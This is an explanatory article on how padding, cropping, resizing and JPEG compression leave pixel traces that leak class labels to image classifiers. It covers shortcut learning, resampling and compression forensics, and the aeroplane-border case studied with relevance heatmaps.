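# How padding, cropping, resizing and compression leak class labels to image models

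## What does it mean for preprocessing to leak the label?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" and "dog" or "pneumonia" and "healthy". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from a training set of thousands or millions of pictures, each paired with its correct class, called the label. The network receives each picture as a grid of numbers. After a camera or scanner captures an image, it is usually saved in a file format, cropped and resized before it reaches the network. Preprocessing is everything that happens to an image between capture and the model's input.

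Preprocessing leaks the label when padding, cropping, resizing or compression leaves a pattern in the pixels that separates the classes in the data set but has nothing to do with the intended task. A network can then score well by detecting that pattern. The risk is greatest when the classes come from different sources. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists image size, aspect ratio, compression format and source-specific processing among the properties that can stand in for the label when researchers collect real and AI-generated pictures separately. For medical images, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts and differences in resolution as such properties.

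### From sensor to model input

When a camera takes a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, light reaches the sensor through a mosaic of colour filters, so each pixel records only red, green or blue. A dedicated chip in the camera, the image signal processor, turns these readings into an ordinary picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual order of operations. The chip corrects the sensor's offset and replaces dead pixels, estimates the two missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), removes noise, scales the colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral (white balance), converts the camera's colours to a standard colour space, compresses the range of brightness and sharpens the edges. The brightness step includes gamma compression, which replaces a brightness *p* with *Ap*^γ, where γ is between 0 and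 1 (*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, 2017). Two cameras with different settings for any of these operations will produce different pixel values from the same scene.

File compression then reduces the number of bytes needed to store the image. JPEG, the most common format, splits the image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest detail. The JPEG quality factor, usually a number from 1 to 100, controls the rounding, and a lower factor means more information is lost. The file also carries image metadata, such as width, height and camera model, which describes the file rather than the scene.

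The remaining steps fit the picture to the network. Cropping keeps one rectangle of the picture and discards the rest. Resizing computes a new, usually smaller, grid of pixels from the old one. Border padding adds pixels around the picture until it has the required shape. Normalisation shifts and scales the pixel values into the network's input range.

PyTorch's *resnet50* page documents a typical recipe for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The software resizes the picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side, crops a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel (0.485, 0.456 and 0.406) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). The example photograph shrinks to 341 by 256 pixels, and the crop keeps about 57% of those pixels. A newer version of the same network resizes to 232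 pixels instead of 256, so recipes can differ even for the same architecture in the same library. Developers who need to keep the edges of a picture pad it to a square instead of cropping it.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) divides the settings along this chain into two groups. Acquisition parameters, such as camera model, exposure and focal length, are fixed once the picture is taken. Processing parameters, such as the amount of compression or the resizing method, can still change afterwards. The division matters when repairing a data set, because its maker can resize or recompress every file but can seldom retake the photographs.

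### Leaks in the data, shortcuts in the model

Label leakage is information in the input that predicts the label in the data set but would not be available, or would not predict it, in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, similarly define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. Whether something counts as a leak therefore depends on the intended use. Aspect ratio is fair evidence for a program that sorts passport photographs from holiday snaps, because passport photographs will keep their prescribed shape, but it is a leak if the program is supposed to recognise faces.

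A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the accidental correlation behind it changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned to classify by location. The object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have solved the original task equally well, so the training data gave the network no basis for choosing the intended rule.

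Leakage is thus a property of a data set together with its intended use, while a shortcut is a property of a trained model, so a data set can leak without a given model exploiting the leak. Terminology varies between fields, and Müller and Berens note that "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder" are all used for much the same phenomenon.

### How a trace comes to line up with the label

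Sometimes the label leaks at capture, before any preprocessing. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token that the hospital's staff placed in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

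In other data sets, the difference arises after the images are made. Photographs of both classes may come from the same cameras, but only one class passes through an editing program or a website that compresses every upload. File format can separate classes in this way. In GenImage, a benchmark of real and AI-generated images, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are not.

In the least obvious case, a preprocessing step treats every picture identically but makes an existing difference between the classes visible. Suppose class A consists of 500 photographs of barns in 4:3 landscape format, and class B of 500 photographs of churches from an app that saves everything as a square. A script scales each picture to a width of 224 pixels and fills any height missing from 224 pixels with black. The churches fill the frame, but the barns are only 168 pixels high, so the script adds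 28 black rows above and 28 below each barn, which together make up a quarter of the input. The rule "barn if the top left corner is pure black, otherwise church" can then classify nearly all 1,000 pictures correctly without using any information about the buildings.

The script contains no bug, and it treated both classes alike, but it turned a difference in width and height into a pattern of pixels in a fixed place. Normalisation does not hide that pattern. With PyTorch's constants, every black pixel in the bar becomes roughly −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 in the three colour channels. Stretching the pictures instead of padding them would avoid the bars but squeeze every barn sideways by a quarter. A central crop would avoid both bars and distortion but cut off the barns' left and right edges. Outside the toy example, a classifier of everyday photographs learned to rely on padding in this way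 for pictures of aeroplanes.

### Two conditions for a leak

A trace leaks the label only if it is associated with the label and the model can recover it from its input. The camera model may be easy to infer from the pixels, but it reveals nothing about the class if each camera took the same share of the images in every class. A network that receives only pixels can't use a file name such as "barn_017.jpg", even though the name contains the class.

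*Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for checking data sets before training a task model, uses the same two conditions but calls them "utility" and "detectability". It measures detectability by training a network to predict an attribute, such as the scanner, from the images. A later version for medical data, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), prioritizes attributes that rank high on both measures for further checks. It rightly presents them as hypotheses about what a model might exploit, because a model may not use every leak available to it.

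Whether a model takes the shortcut depends partly on how easy the trace is to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In one experiment, they drew a circle and a square in each picture, coloured each shape according to a separate feature, and varied the sizes. When the size ratio was four in the circle's favour, a ResNet-18 tended to rely on the circle's colour even where the square's colour predicted the label more reliably. In their synthetic data, linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and adding depth increased it.

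The result suggests that a network may rely on the black bars to tell barns from churches, rather than on the architecture, even if a few churches have bars too, because a bar covering a quarter of the input is a highly available feature. However, the experiment used simple coloured shapes, so it doesn't show how often networks trained on real photographs would do the same.

### Measuring the association

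In real data sets, image format rarely separates the classes as cleanly as in the toy example. Suppose that 400 of the 500 barns and 100 of the 500 churches are in the 4:3 format.

| | Black bars | No bars |
|---|---|---|
| Barns | 400 | 100 |
| Churches | 100 | 400 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two classes. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose barns are the positive class, and a picture scores 1 if it has bars and 0 if it doesn't. A random barn scores higher than a random church in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

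The same measure shows how well file properties alone predict a benchmark's labels. CASIA v2.0 contains 12,614 authentic and tampered photographs. Of the tampered ones, 60% are TIFF files, while every authentic one is a JPEG or BMP file. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) reports that, without any image content, a classifier given only width, height, aspect ratio and file size reached an AUROC of 0.919, and one given all the metadata reached 0.924. These results show that file properties are associated with the label, but not whether a forgery detector that works on pixels can recover those properties. Such a detector doesn't receive the file size and would have to infer the format from traces in the picture.

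Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical variables, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and unlike AUROC it handles any number of classes. It starts from a table of counts. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images with trace $i$ and label $j$, $n_i$ and $n_j$ the row and column totals, and $n$ the number of images. Then

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(r-1,\;c-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\left(n_{ij}-n_i n_j/n\right)^2}{n_i n_j/n},$$

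where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of rows and columns. The term $n_i n_j/n$ is the count to expect if trace and label were unrelated. For the barns and churches it is 250 in every cell, each cell is 150 away from it, χ² comes to 360, and V is √0.36 = 0.6. *Biased Heritage* (2025) uses the same statistic to measure how strongly demographic groups go with particular labels in data sets of facial expressions.

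V is much lower in large photographic collections. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports a V of 0.047 between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet-1k, a standard training set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Without a correction, V is above zero even for unrelated variables when there are many classes, and with ImageNet-1k's dimensions chance alone would give about 0.03. But V can also be low when there is a strong link in a few classes. If every image in one class out of a thousand carried some trace, and half the images in each of the other classes did, V would be only about 0.03.

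### Neighbouring problems

Two other faults can look like a preprocessing leak. One is duplication, where some test images also occur in the training set and the model can score well by memorising them. In the barn and church example, the black bars reveal the class even when no test image appears in the training set.

Label leakage also differs from fragility. A fragile model may fail on blurred, noisy or heavily compressed pictures because the damage has destroyed the detail it needs. Ramos and colleagues note that most research on robustness trains models on clean pictures and tests them on severely damaged ones. They instead study variations that are often invisible to people and leave the content intact. Blur tends to make a fragile classifier less accurate on all classes, whereas a classifier that relies on black bars makes predictable errors, such as answering "barn" when bars are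 added to a picture of a church.

Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy helps to place the problem among other kinds of leakage. They began from surveys of errors in 17 scientific fields, which together affected 294 papers. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The taxonomy has eight types under three headings:

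- no clean separation of training and test data, which includes duplicates;
- features that the model should not legitimately have, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure;
- a test set that does not come from the distribution about which the researchers make their claim.

One type under the first heading, "pre-processing on training and test set", covers steps that carry information across the split between training and test data. For instance, a researcher might fill in missing values using the whole data set, or duplicate rare examples before dividing it. The script that padded the barns doesn't belong to this type, because it handled each picture separately.

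Black bars belong under the second heading, as an illegitimate proxy for the label. They often belong under the third as well, because the test pictures went through the same pipeline as the training pictures, while the pictures in real use will not. Kapoor and Narayanan put pneumonia classifiers that fail at a new hospital under the third heading, as a case of sampling bias. Their remedy for illegitimate features is to have researchers justify every feature or set of features that a model uses. That works well for a table of patient records, where a researcher can delete the column for blood-pressure drugs. But an input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, and the black bars are not a separate feature that a researcher could delete.

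## How can a network tell an image's original size and format after resizing?

Stretching every picture to fill the 224 by 224 square avoids black bars and gives all inputs the same number of pixels. But an enlarged thumbnail and a shrunken 12-megapixel photograph still differ in how neighbouring pixels relate. If one class consists mainly of small originals, those differences predict the label.

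To resize, or resample, a picture, a program lays the new grid of pixels over the old one. Most new pixels fall between old ones, so the program estimates their values from the neighbours, which is called interpolation. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the common methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen.

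### Enlarging a small picture

Suppose a script enlarges a picture from 128 to 224 pixels in width. One step in the new grid covers 128/224, or 4/7, of an old pixel. Seven steps therefore cover exactly four old pixels, after which the two grids line up as before and the same weights come round again. With bilinear interpolation, seven consecutive pixels in a row get these weights:

| New pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
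|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on left neighbour | 3/14 | 9/14 | 1/14 | 7/14 | 13/14 | 5/14 | 11/14 |
| Weight on right neighbour | 11/14 | 5/14 | 13/14 | 7/14 | 1/14 | 9/14 | 3/14 |
| Noise variance that remains | 66% | 54% | 87% | 50% | 87% | 54% | 66% |

The last line assumes that the camera's noise is independent from one old pixel to the next. A weighted average with weights *w* and 1 − *w* then has *w*² + (1 − *w*)² times the noise variance of a single old pixel. The fourth pixel mixes two old pixels equally and loses half the variance, while the third and fifth are nearly copies of an old pixel and lose little. The noise in the enlarged picture therefore weakens and strengthens with a period of seven pixels, too faintly for people to notice.

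For any other size, the period is the denominator of the old size divided by the new size, reduced to lowest terms. A 112-pixel picture resized to 224 pixels gives 1/2, so its period is 2 pixels. A 192-pixel picture gives 6/7, which has a period of 7 pixels. The 128-pixel picture has the same period, so the period alone doesn't always identify the original size.

A network can tell those two apart by the amount of fine detail. The finest pattern a grid can hold is alternating light and dark pixels, which is one cycle every two pixels, or 0.5 cycles per pixel. Enlarging the 128-pixel picture by a factor of 1.75 stretches its finest pattern to 0.5/1.75 = 0.286 cycles per pixel. Above that frequency, the enlarged picture contains almost nothing except faint interpolation residues, whereas a sharp photograph taken at full size has texture up to 0.5. In the enlarged 192-pixel picture, detail stops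 at 0.429.

### Shrinking a large picture

Shrinking has the opposite problem, because the old picture contains detail that is too fine for the new grid. Suppose a script reduces a picture from 896 to 224 pixels by keeping every fourth pixel, and the picture shows a fence whose stripes repeat every 5 pixels. The kept pixels fall at different points in the stripes' cycle, and the stripes in the small picture repeat every 5 new pixels. Those correspond to 20 old pixels, so the stripes look four times too wide. When fine detail turns into false coarse detail like this, it is called aliasing.

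*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) explains that the standard remedy is to blur the picture before discarding pixels, using a wider blur the more the picture shrinks. Averaging each group of four pixels would cut the contrast of the false stripes to a quarter, and better filters cut it further.

Both ways of shrinking leave a trace of the original size. Without smoothing, a larger original usually produces more aliasing. With smoothing, a larger original produces less noise because more old pixels are averaged into each new one. Reducing an 896-pixel picture to 224 pixels averages about 16 old pixels into each new one and cuts independent noise to a quarter, while reducing a 448-pixel picture to the same size averages about four and halves the noise. Noise is a weaker clue than the repeating pattern in an enlargement because it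 also depends on the camera and the light.

Resizing can also leave traces of the original shape. If a script resizes a 500 by 375 picture to 224 by 224, the width shrinks to 44.8% and the height to 59.7%. Objects become 1.33 times too tall for their width, and wheels turn into upright ellipses.

### How reliably networks recover the size

Researchers in image forensics have used these traces for two decades, because someone who pastes a face into a photograph usually has to resize the face first. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of resampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) describes a method for detecting the correlations that interpolation creates between neighbouring pixels. In the simplest case, a program doubles the length of a row by inserting the average of each pair of neighbours between them. Every second pixel can then be predicted exactly from the pixels beside it. An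 analyst doesn't know in advance which pixels the program inserted or how it weighted their neighbours, so the method guesses the weights, marks the pixels that fit them, re-estimates the weights from those pixels, and repeats. If the marked pixels form a regular pattern, the image has probably been resampled.

Early detectors failed easily under JPEG compression, which adds its own periodic pattern. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Resampling detection of recompressed images via dual-stream convolutional neural network*, trained a network to detect resizing despite compression. Its first layer compares each pixel with the average of its two neighbours, which suppresses most of the picture's content. They scaled photographs by 15 factors between 50% and 200%, cut out the central 256 by 256 pixels and compressed the result at a random quality factor between 50 and 100. The network's accuracy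 at identifying the scaling factor ranged from 92% for pictures at half size to 99.6% for pictures at double size.

However, all the training photographs came from a single camera model. On photographs from 27 other cameras, the accuracy of a version that detected enlargement to 150% fell from 99.9% to 90% at quality 85, and from 99.5% to about 80% at quality 65. The problem is easier in a data set with a leak, because the training and test images have the same mixture of cameras and sizes.

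Cao and colleagues designed their network to find resampling, but Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that ordinary classifiers can pick up original size without being designed to. They trained three standard networks to tell which of three large web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. Every picture entered the network at 224 by 224 pixels, and the training included random crops, blur and colour changes. The networks were right 84 to 87% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

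To see what the networks relied on, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave them 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. When the textures started out at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640, where CC is more common, they assigned 49 to 57% to CC. The researchers also shrank all pictures to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, and accuracy fell to between 68 and 72%. That drop is harder to interpret than the texture results, and so weaker evidence, because shrinking the pictures destroys real detail along with the resampling traces.

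Some detectors now deliberately use the same traces. Image generators commonly enlarge a small internal grid to produce the finished picture. *EviDet* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, shrinks each input to 60, 75 and 90% of its size, scales it back up, and measures how the finest detail changes.

### What JPEG leaves in the pixels

JPEG first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at reduced resolution. It then splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the discrete cosine transform rewrites each block's 64 pixel values as the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. The program divides each strength by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

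The quality factor sets the step sizes. In the most widely used table for brightness, the step for the finest diagonal pattern is 99 at quality 50, 50 at quality 75 and 20 at quality 90. If that pattern has a strength of 24 in a block, then at quality 90 the encoder divides 24 by 20 and rounds the result, 1.2, to 1. A program that opens the file restores the strength as 20. At quality 75, 24/50 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears.

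Compression thus leaves wave strengths that cluster at multiples of the step size, and faint edges where neighbouring blocks no longer match. A photograph from a PNG file, which stores pixels without loss, has neither unless it was previously saved as a JPEG. People rarely see the difference at moderate quality, but Parmar and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares two sets of images by the statistics of a pretrained network's features, and is 0 for identical sets. They saved photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels once as PNG and once as JPEG at quality 75. The FID between the two versions was about 21, compared with around 3 between real faces and the output of StyleGAN2, a strong face generator at the time. Ramos and colleagues found that even large pretrained encoders not trained for this purpose carry information about compression.

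Resizing a JPEG picture moves the block edges but doesn't necessarily remove them. In the picture enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels, each block becomes 14 pixels wide. In the squeezed 500 by 375 picture, each block measures about 3.6 by 4.8 pixels, so the remains of the grid carry information about size and shape as well as format. In a photograph 2,048 pixels wide, the blocks shrink to less than one pixel, so the grid is no longer visible. Parmar and colleagues similarly found that compression had a larger effect on smaller images.

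Saving a picture as JPEG a second time leaves another trace. Suppose the first compression rounds a wave strength to a multiple of 7, such as 0, 7, 14, 21 or 28, and the second uses steps of 3. Dividing those numbers by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 5, 7 and 9, so the values 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 never occur. A picture compressed only once, in steps of 3, would contain all of these values. In practice, a program rounds pixels to whole numbers between the two compressions, so the missing values do appear, but less often than they would after a single compression.

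The gaps appear only if both compressions use the same block grid. If someone crops or resizes the picture between compressions, the second grid no longer matches the first, and the file may contain traces of both. Recompressing every file in a mixed data set at one quality setting doesn't make the classes identical, because pictures that were already JPEGs carry the marks of two compressions and the others carry the marks of only one.

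### Two software libraries, two classes

A resizing method such as "bilinear" can work differently in different software. The Python image library PIL (now maintained as Pillow) uses a wider smoothing filter the more it shrinks an image. When Parmar and colleagues compared libraries in 2021, OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not do this by default, and all three produced aliasing.

Parmar and colleagues shrank one set of face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels in several ways and compared each result with PIL's bicubic version:

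| Resizing function | FID from PIL bicubic, same photographs |
|---|---|
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 |
| Nearest neighbour | 7.43 |

When they used PIL bicubic throughout, the FID between the real faces and StyleGAN2's faces was 2.98. By this measure, switching from PIL to PyTorch changed the real photographs more than replacing them with generated faces did. The two PIL methods differ much less from each other, so whether the software smooths properly matters more here than which filter it uses.

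Libraries can produce different results even with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which involves no averaging. Wang and colleagues reduced a synthetic 6 by 6 pattern to 3 by 3 pixels, and the result was entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV because the two libraries round positions differently. Opening a JPEG file can also introduce differences, since the standard doesn't require decoders to produce identical pixels, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out. *SysNoise* (2023) lists conversion between colour formats as another source of mismatch.

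Suppose one student prepares the barns with PIL and another prepares the churches with OpenCV. Both choose bilinear resizing to 224 by 224, and both folders look fine. But only the churches have jagged edges, and a network can use those edges to separate the classes. Once the classifier is in use, one library resizes every picture. If that library is OpenCV, barns will have jagged edges too, and the classifier will tend to label them as churches.

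*Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro, 2017) describes this kind of cue in a network trained on unlabelled pictures. For a shrunken picture, the network had to produce a list of numbers equal to the sum of its lists for the picture's four quarters, as a count of objects would be. Only the whole picture was shrunk, so the network could treat it differently if it detected traces of the shrinking. After training with one resizing method (Lanczos), its error was 0.19 on pictures shrunk the same way and 1.02 on pictures shrunk bilinearly. When the researchers picked one of four methods at random during training, the error stayed between 0.29 and 0.37 for all four.

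The effect on ordinary recognition is much smaller. Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 76.7% to 78.0% across six combinations of library and resizing method, and varied by about 0.03 percentage points across three JPEG decoders. But these figures measure how much a trace disturbs a classifier when the trace doesn't help predict the label, not how well a classifier could detect a trace that did.

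### Recognising a cropped photograph

A network can often tell that a photograph has been cropped, even though cropping leaves every remaining pixel unchanged. In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) took about 700,000 photographs from Flickr, cropped half of them to between 50 and 90% of their original width and height, and trained a network to identify the cropped ones. For each photograph, the network received 16 small high-resolution patches and a thumbnail of 224 by 149 pixels. It was right 86% of the time, while people who looked at 100 of the photographs were right 67% of the time.

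Part of the evidence comes from the lens. Glass bends colours by different amounts, so in many cameras the green part of the image is slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This effect, called chromatic aberration, produces coloured fringes that get wider away from the centre and change direction around it, so a patch with strong fringes probably comes from near the edge of the original photograph. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) had already reported that a network unexpectedly used this cue when it was supposed to learn about objects by predicting how patches fit together. Lenses also darken the corners of a picture, an effect called vignetting. Both effects are roughly symmetrical about the centre of an intact photograph, and an off-centre crop breaks the symmetry.

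The lens cue is weak in any single patch. Van Hoorick and Vondrick's network placed a patch in the correct one of 16 positions 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. That fell to 15% when they removed the colour. But when the network used 16 patches together, it correctly recognised 77% of crops without seeing the thumbnail.

The network that saw only the thumbnail reached 79% accuracy, mostly by using framing. Photographers tend to centre their subject and keep faces whole, so half a face at the edge suggests a crop. On a small set of deliberately tilted photographs, the thumbnail network's accuracy dropped to 58%, while the patch network still reached 70%. Both performed close to chance on pictures of smooth surfaces such as white walls, which have no composition and no edges where the fringes could appear.

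Cropping also reduces the number of pixels, which could have spoiled the experiment if the network detected crops from the resampling traces of a smaller file instead of from the lens or the framing. Van Hoorick and Vondrick write that a network can "trivially" distinguish pictures shrunk from 2,048 by 1,365 pixels from those shrunk from 1,536 by 1,024, even when the interpolation method is random. They give no accuracy figure and cite Noroozi and colleagues, whose experiment concerned the resizing method rather than the original size. Later results by Saleknia and Sabokrou make the claim plausible, but it is not a measured result.

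As a precaution, they resized every picture three times to random dimensions, with a randomly chosen interpolation method each time, before making the thumbnail. To test this, they replaced each crop with a plain rescaling to the same dimensions, which made the file smaller without removing any of the scene. The thumbnail network's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, so it had not been using size to recognise crops. Three random resizings may not erase the original size altogether, since a network built to detect resampling, like that of Cao and colleagues, might still recover some information about it.

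## How do padding and cropping give away the class?

In the barn and church example, padding revealed the class because the two sets of photographs had different shapes. Padding can also reveal the class when the shapes are the same, if what fills the added area depends on the subject. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in a classifier for PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object.

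### Smooth borders as a sign of aeroplanes

The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and padded it to a square by repeating its edge pixels. They then took five crops of 227 by 227 pixels from each square, one at each corner and one in the centre, and added mirror images, which gave 115,300 training images.

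On the 2007 test photographs, the network reached an average precision of 88.1% for aeroplanes, its second-best result among the 20 classes. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The mean over all classes was 72.1%, so there was no reason to suspect a problem from these scores.

For example, scaling reduces a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels to 256 by 192, so the script adds 32 rows of padding above and 32 below to make it square. After the crop to 227 pixels, 35 of these rows remain, about 15% of the input. Each column of padding repeats a single edge pixel, so a street scene with roofs and branches along its top edge gets a band of coloured stripes there. A photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky gets smooth blue bands at the top and bottom.

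Nearly all photographs had padding, whatever they showed, so the class information was mostly in the padding's texture rather than its presence. Some of that information was already in the photograph, since aeroplanes often appear against the sky, but the padding turned a single row of sky pixels into a wide band in a fixed place.

### Finding the pattern in the heatmaps

To see which pixels the network relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's score for a class and passes it back through the layers to the pixels. In its basic form, each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, its relevance is

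$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixel relevances add up to the original score, and a heatmap shows them as colours.

The researchers missed the borders when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but later found them with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). This method sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups so that a person only needs to inspect a few from each. SpRAy shrinks every heatmap, here to 20 by 20 cells, and links it to the most similar ones. If the network recognises a class in several distinct ways, the heatmaps form several clusters with few links between them.

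To count the clusters, SpRAy uses two matrices. The matrix $W$ has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and the diagonal matrix $D$ has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ equals the number of completely separate clusters. (The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$ with the same property.) Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which raises some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. A few very small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap, therefore suggest distinct strategies.

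SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers already knew about. An older type of classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. SpRAy put the heatmaps that focused on the tag into separate clusters. For the neural network, the aeroplane class had unusually large gaps between its smallest eigenvalues. One small cluster contained photographs of planes against blue sky, with much of the relevance along the top and bottom borders.

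### Testing other kinds of padding

A heatmap shows which parts of an image contributed to a score, but not how the score would change with a different border. So Lapuschkin and colleagues compared padding with copied edge pixels to five alternatives: mirrored picture content, a central crop without padding, sky blue, a single random colour, and random noise. On aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours did.

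Mirroring, cropping and noise again lowered the aeroplane score on photographs without aeroplanes, but a uniform fill of a suitable colour raised it. These photographs are better evidence that the network responded to the border itself, because they contained no aeroplane that the change could have enlarged or cut off.

They also split these photographs by shape. About 3,800 were landscape, with padding above and below, and about 900 were portrait, with padding at the sides. Uniform padding raised the aeroplane score more in the landscape group. The researchers think this is because a photographer who points the camera at the sky leaves out roofs and other objects near the ground, so aeroplane pictures typically have smooth top and bottom edges.

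For each class, the researchers compared the average relevance of pixels inside and outside the object's box. For aeroplanes, most of the relevance was on the plane, so the border was not the network's main evidence. They still warned that a camera watching the sky might produce many false alarms. That is plausible, but they measured changes in score on benchmark photographs, not false alarms from such a camera.

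### How zero padding marks the edge

Besides any border padding in the input image, most convolutional networks add their own padding inside each layer. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 weights, across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, the result should depend on the values under the filter and not on the filter's position. But at the edge, part of the filter extends past the input, and the network usually fills in the missing values with zeros.

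A single row of numbers shows the effect. Suppose every input value is 1 and the filter adds each value to its two neighbours:

| Distance from the edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 27 |

The input is uniform, but after three layers the first three positions all have different values. The padding's effect spreads one position further inward with each layer, and faster in networks that reduce the resolution.

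Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues observed this in a traffic-light detector in *Mind the Pad* (2020). When they gave it an input of all zeros, lines appeared along the borders of its internal maps and spread inward in the deeper layers. One of these lines created a blind spot. A clearly visible traffic light scored only 7% inside it, but scored high when the researchers moved the scene up or down. The detector could find traffic lights there when the padding mirrored the values at the edge.

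The usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels adds another asymmetry, because the layers of a ResNet that halve the resolution then use the padding zeros only at the top and left. Training with 225 by 225 pixels avoids this and raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 75.7% to 76.0%.

Networks trained only to recognise objects retain this information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze such networks and trained a small layer on their features to output the same left-to-right gradient for every picture. The rank correlation between its output and the true gradient was 0.74 with features from VGG16 and 0.93 with features from ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the layer worked directly on the pixels. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 reduced its correlation to 0.38. They did not retrain the network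 afterwards, so part of the drop may come from disrupting the trained network.

*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) tested whether a network would use position in the image to predict a class. Each picture showed a red block and a green block on a black background, and the network had to tell which was on the left. In training, pairs with red on the left were near the top, and those with green on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

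| Treatment of the edge | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, reversed positions |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Values wrapped round from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that the whole filter passes over every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

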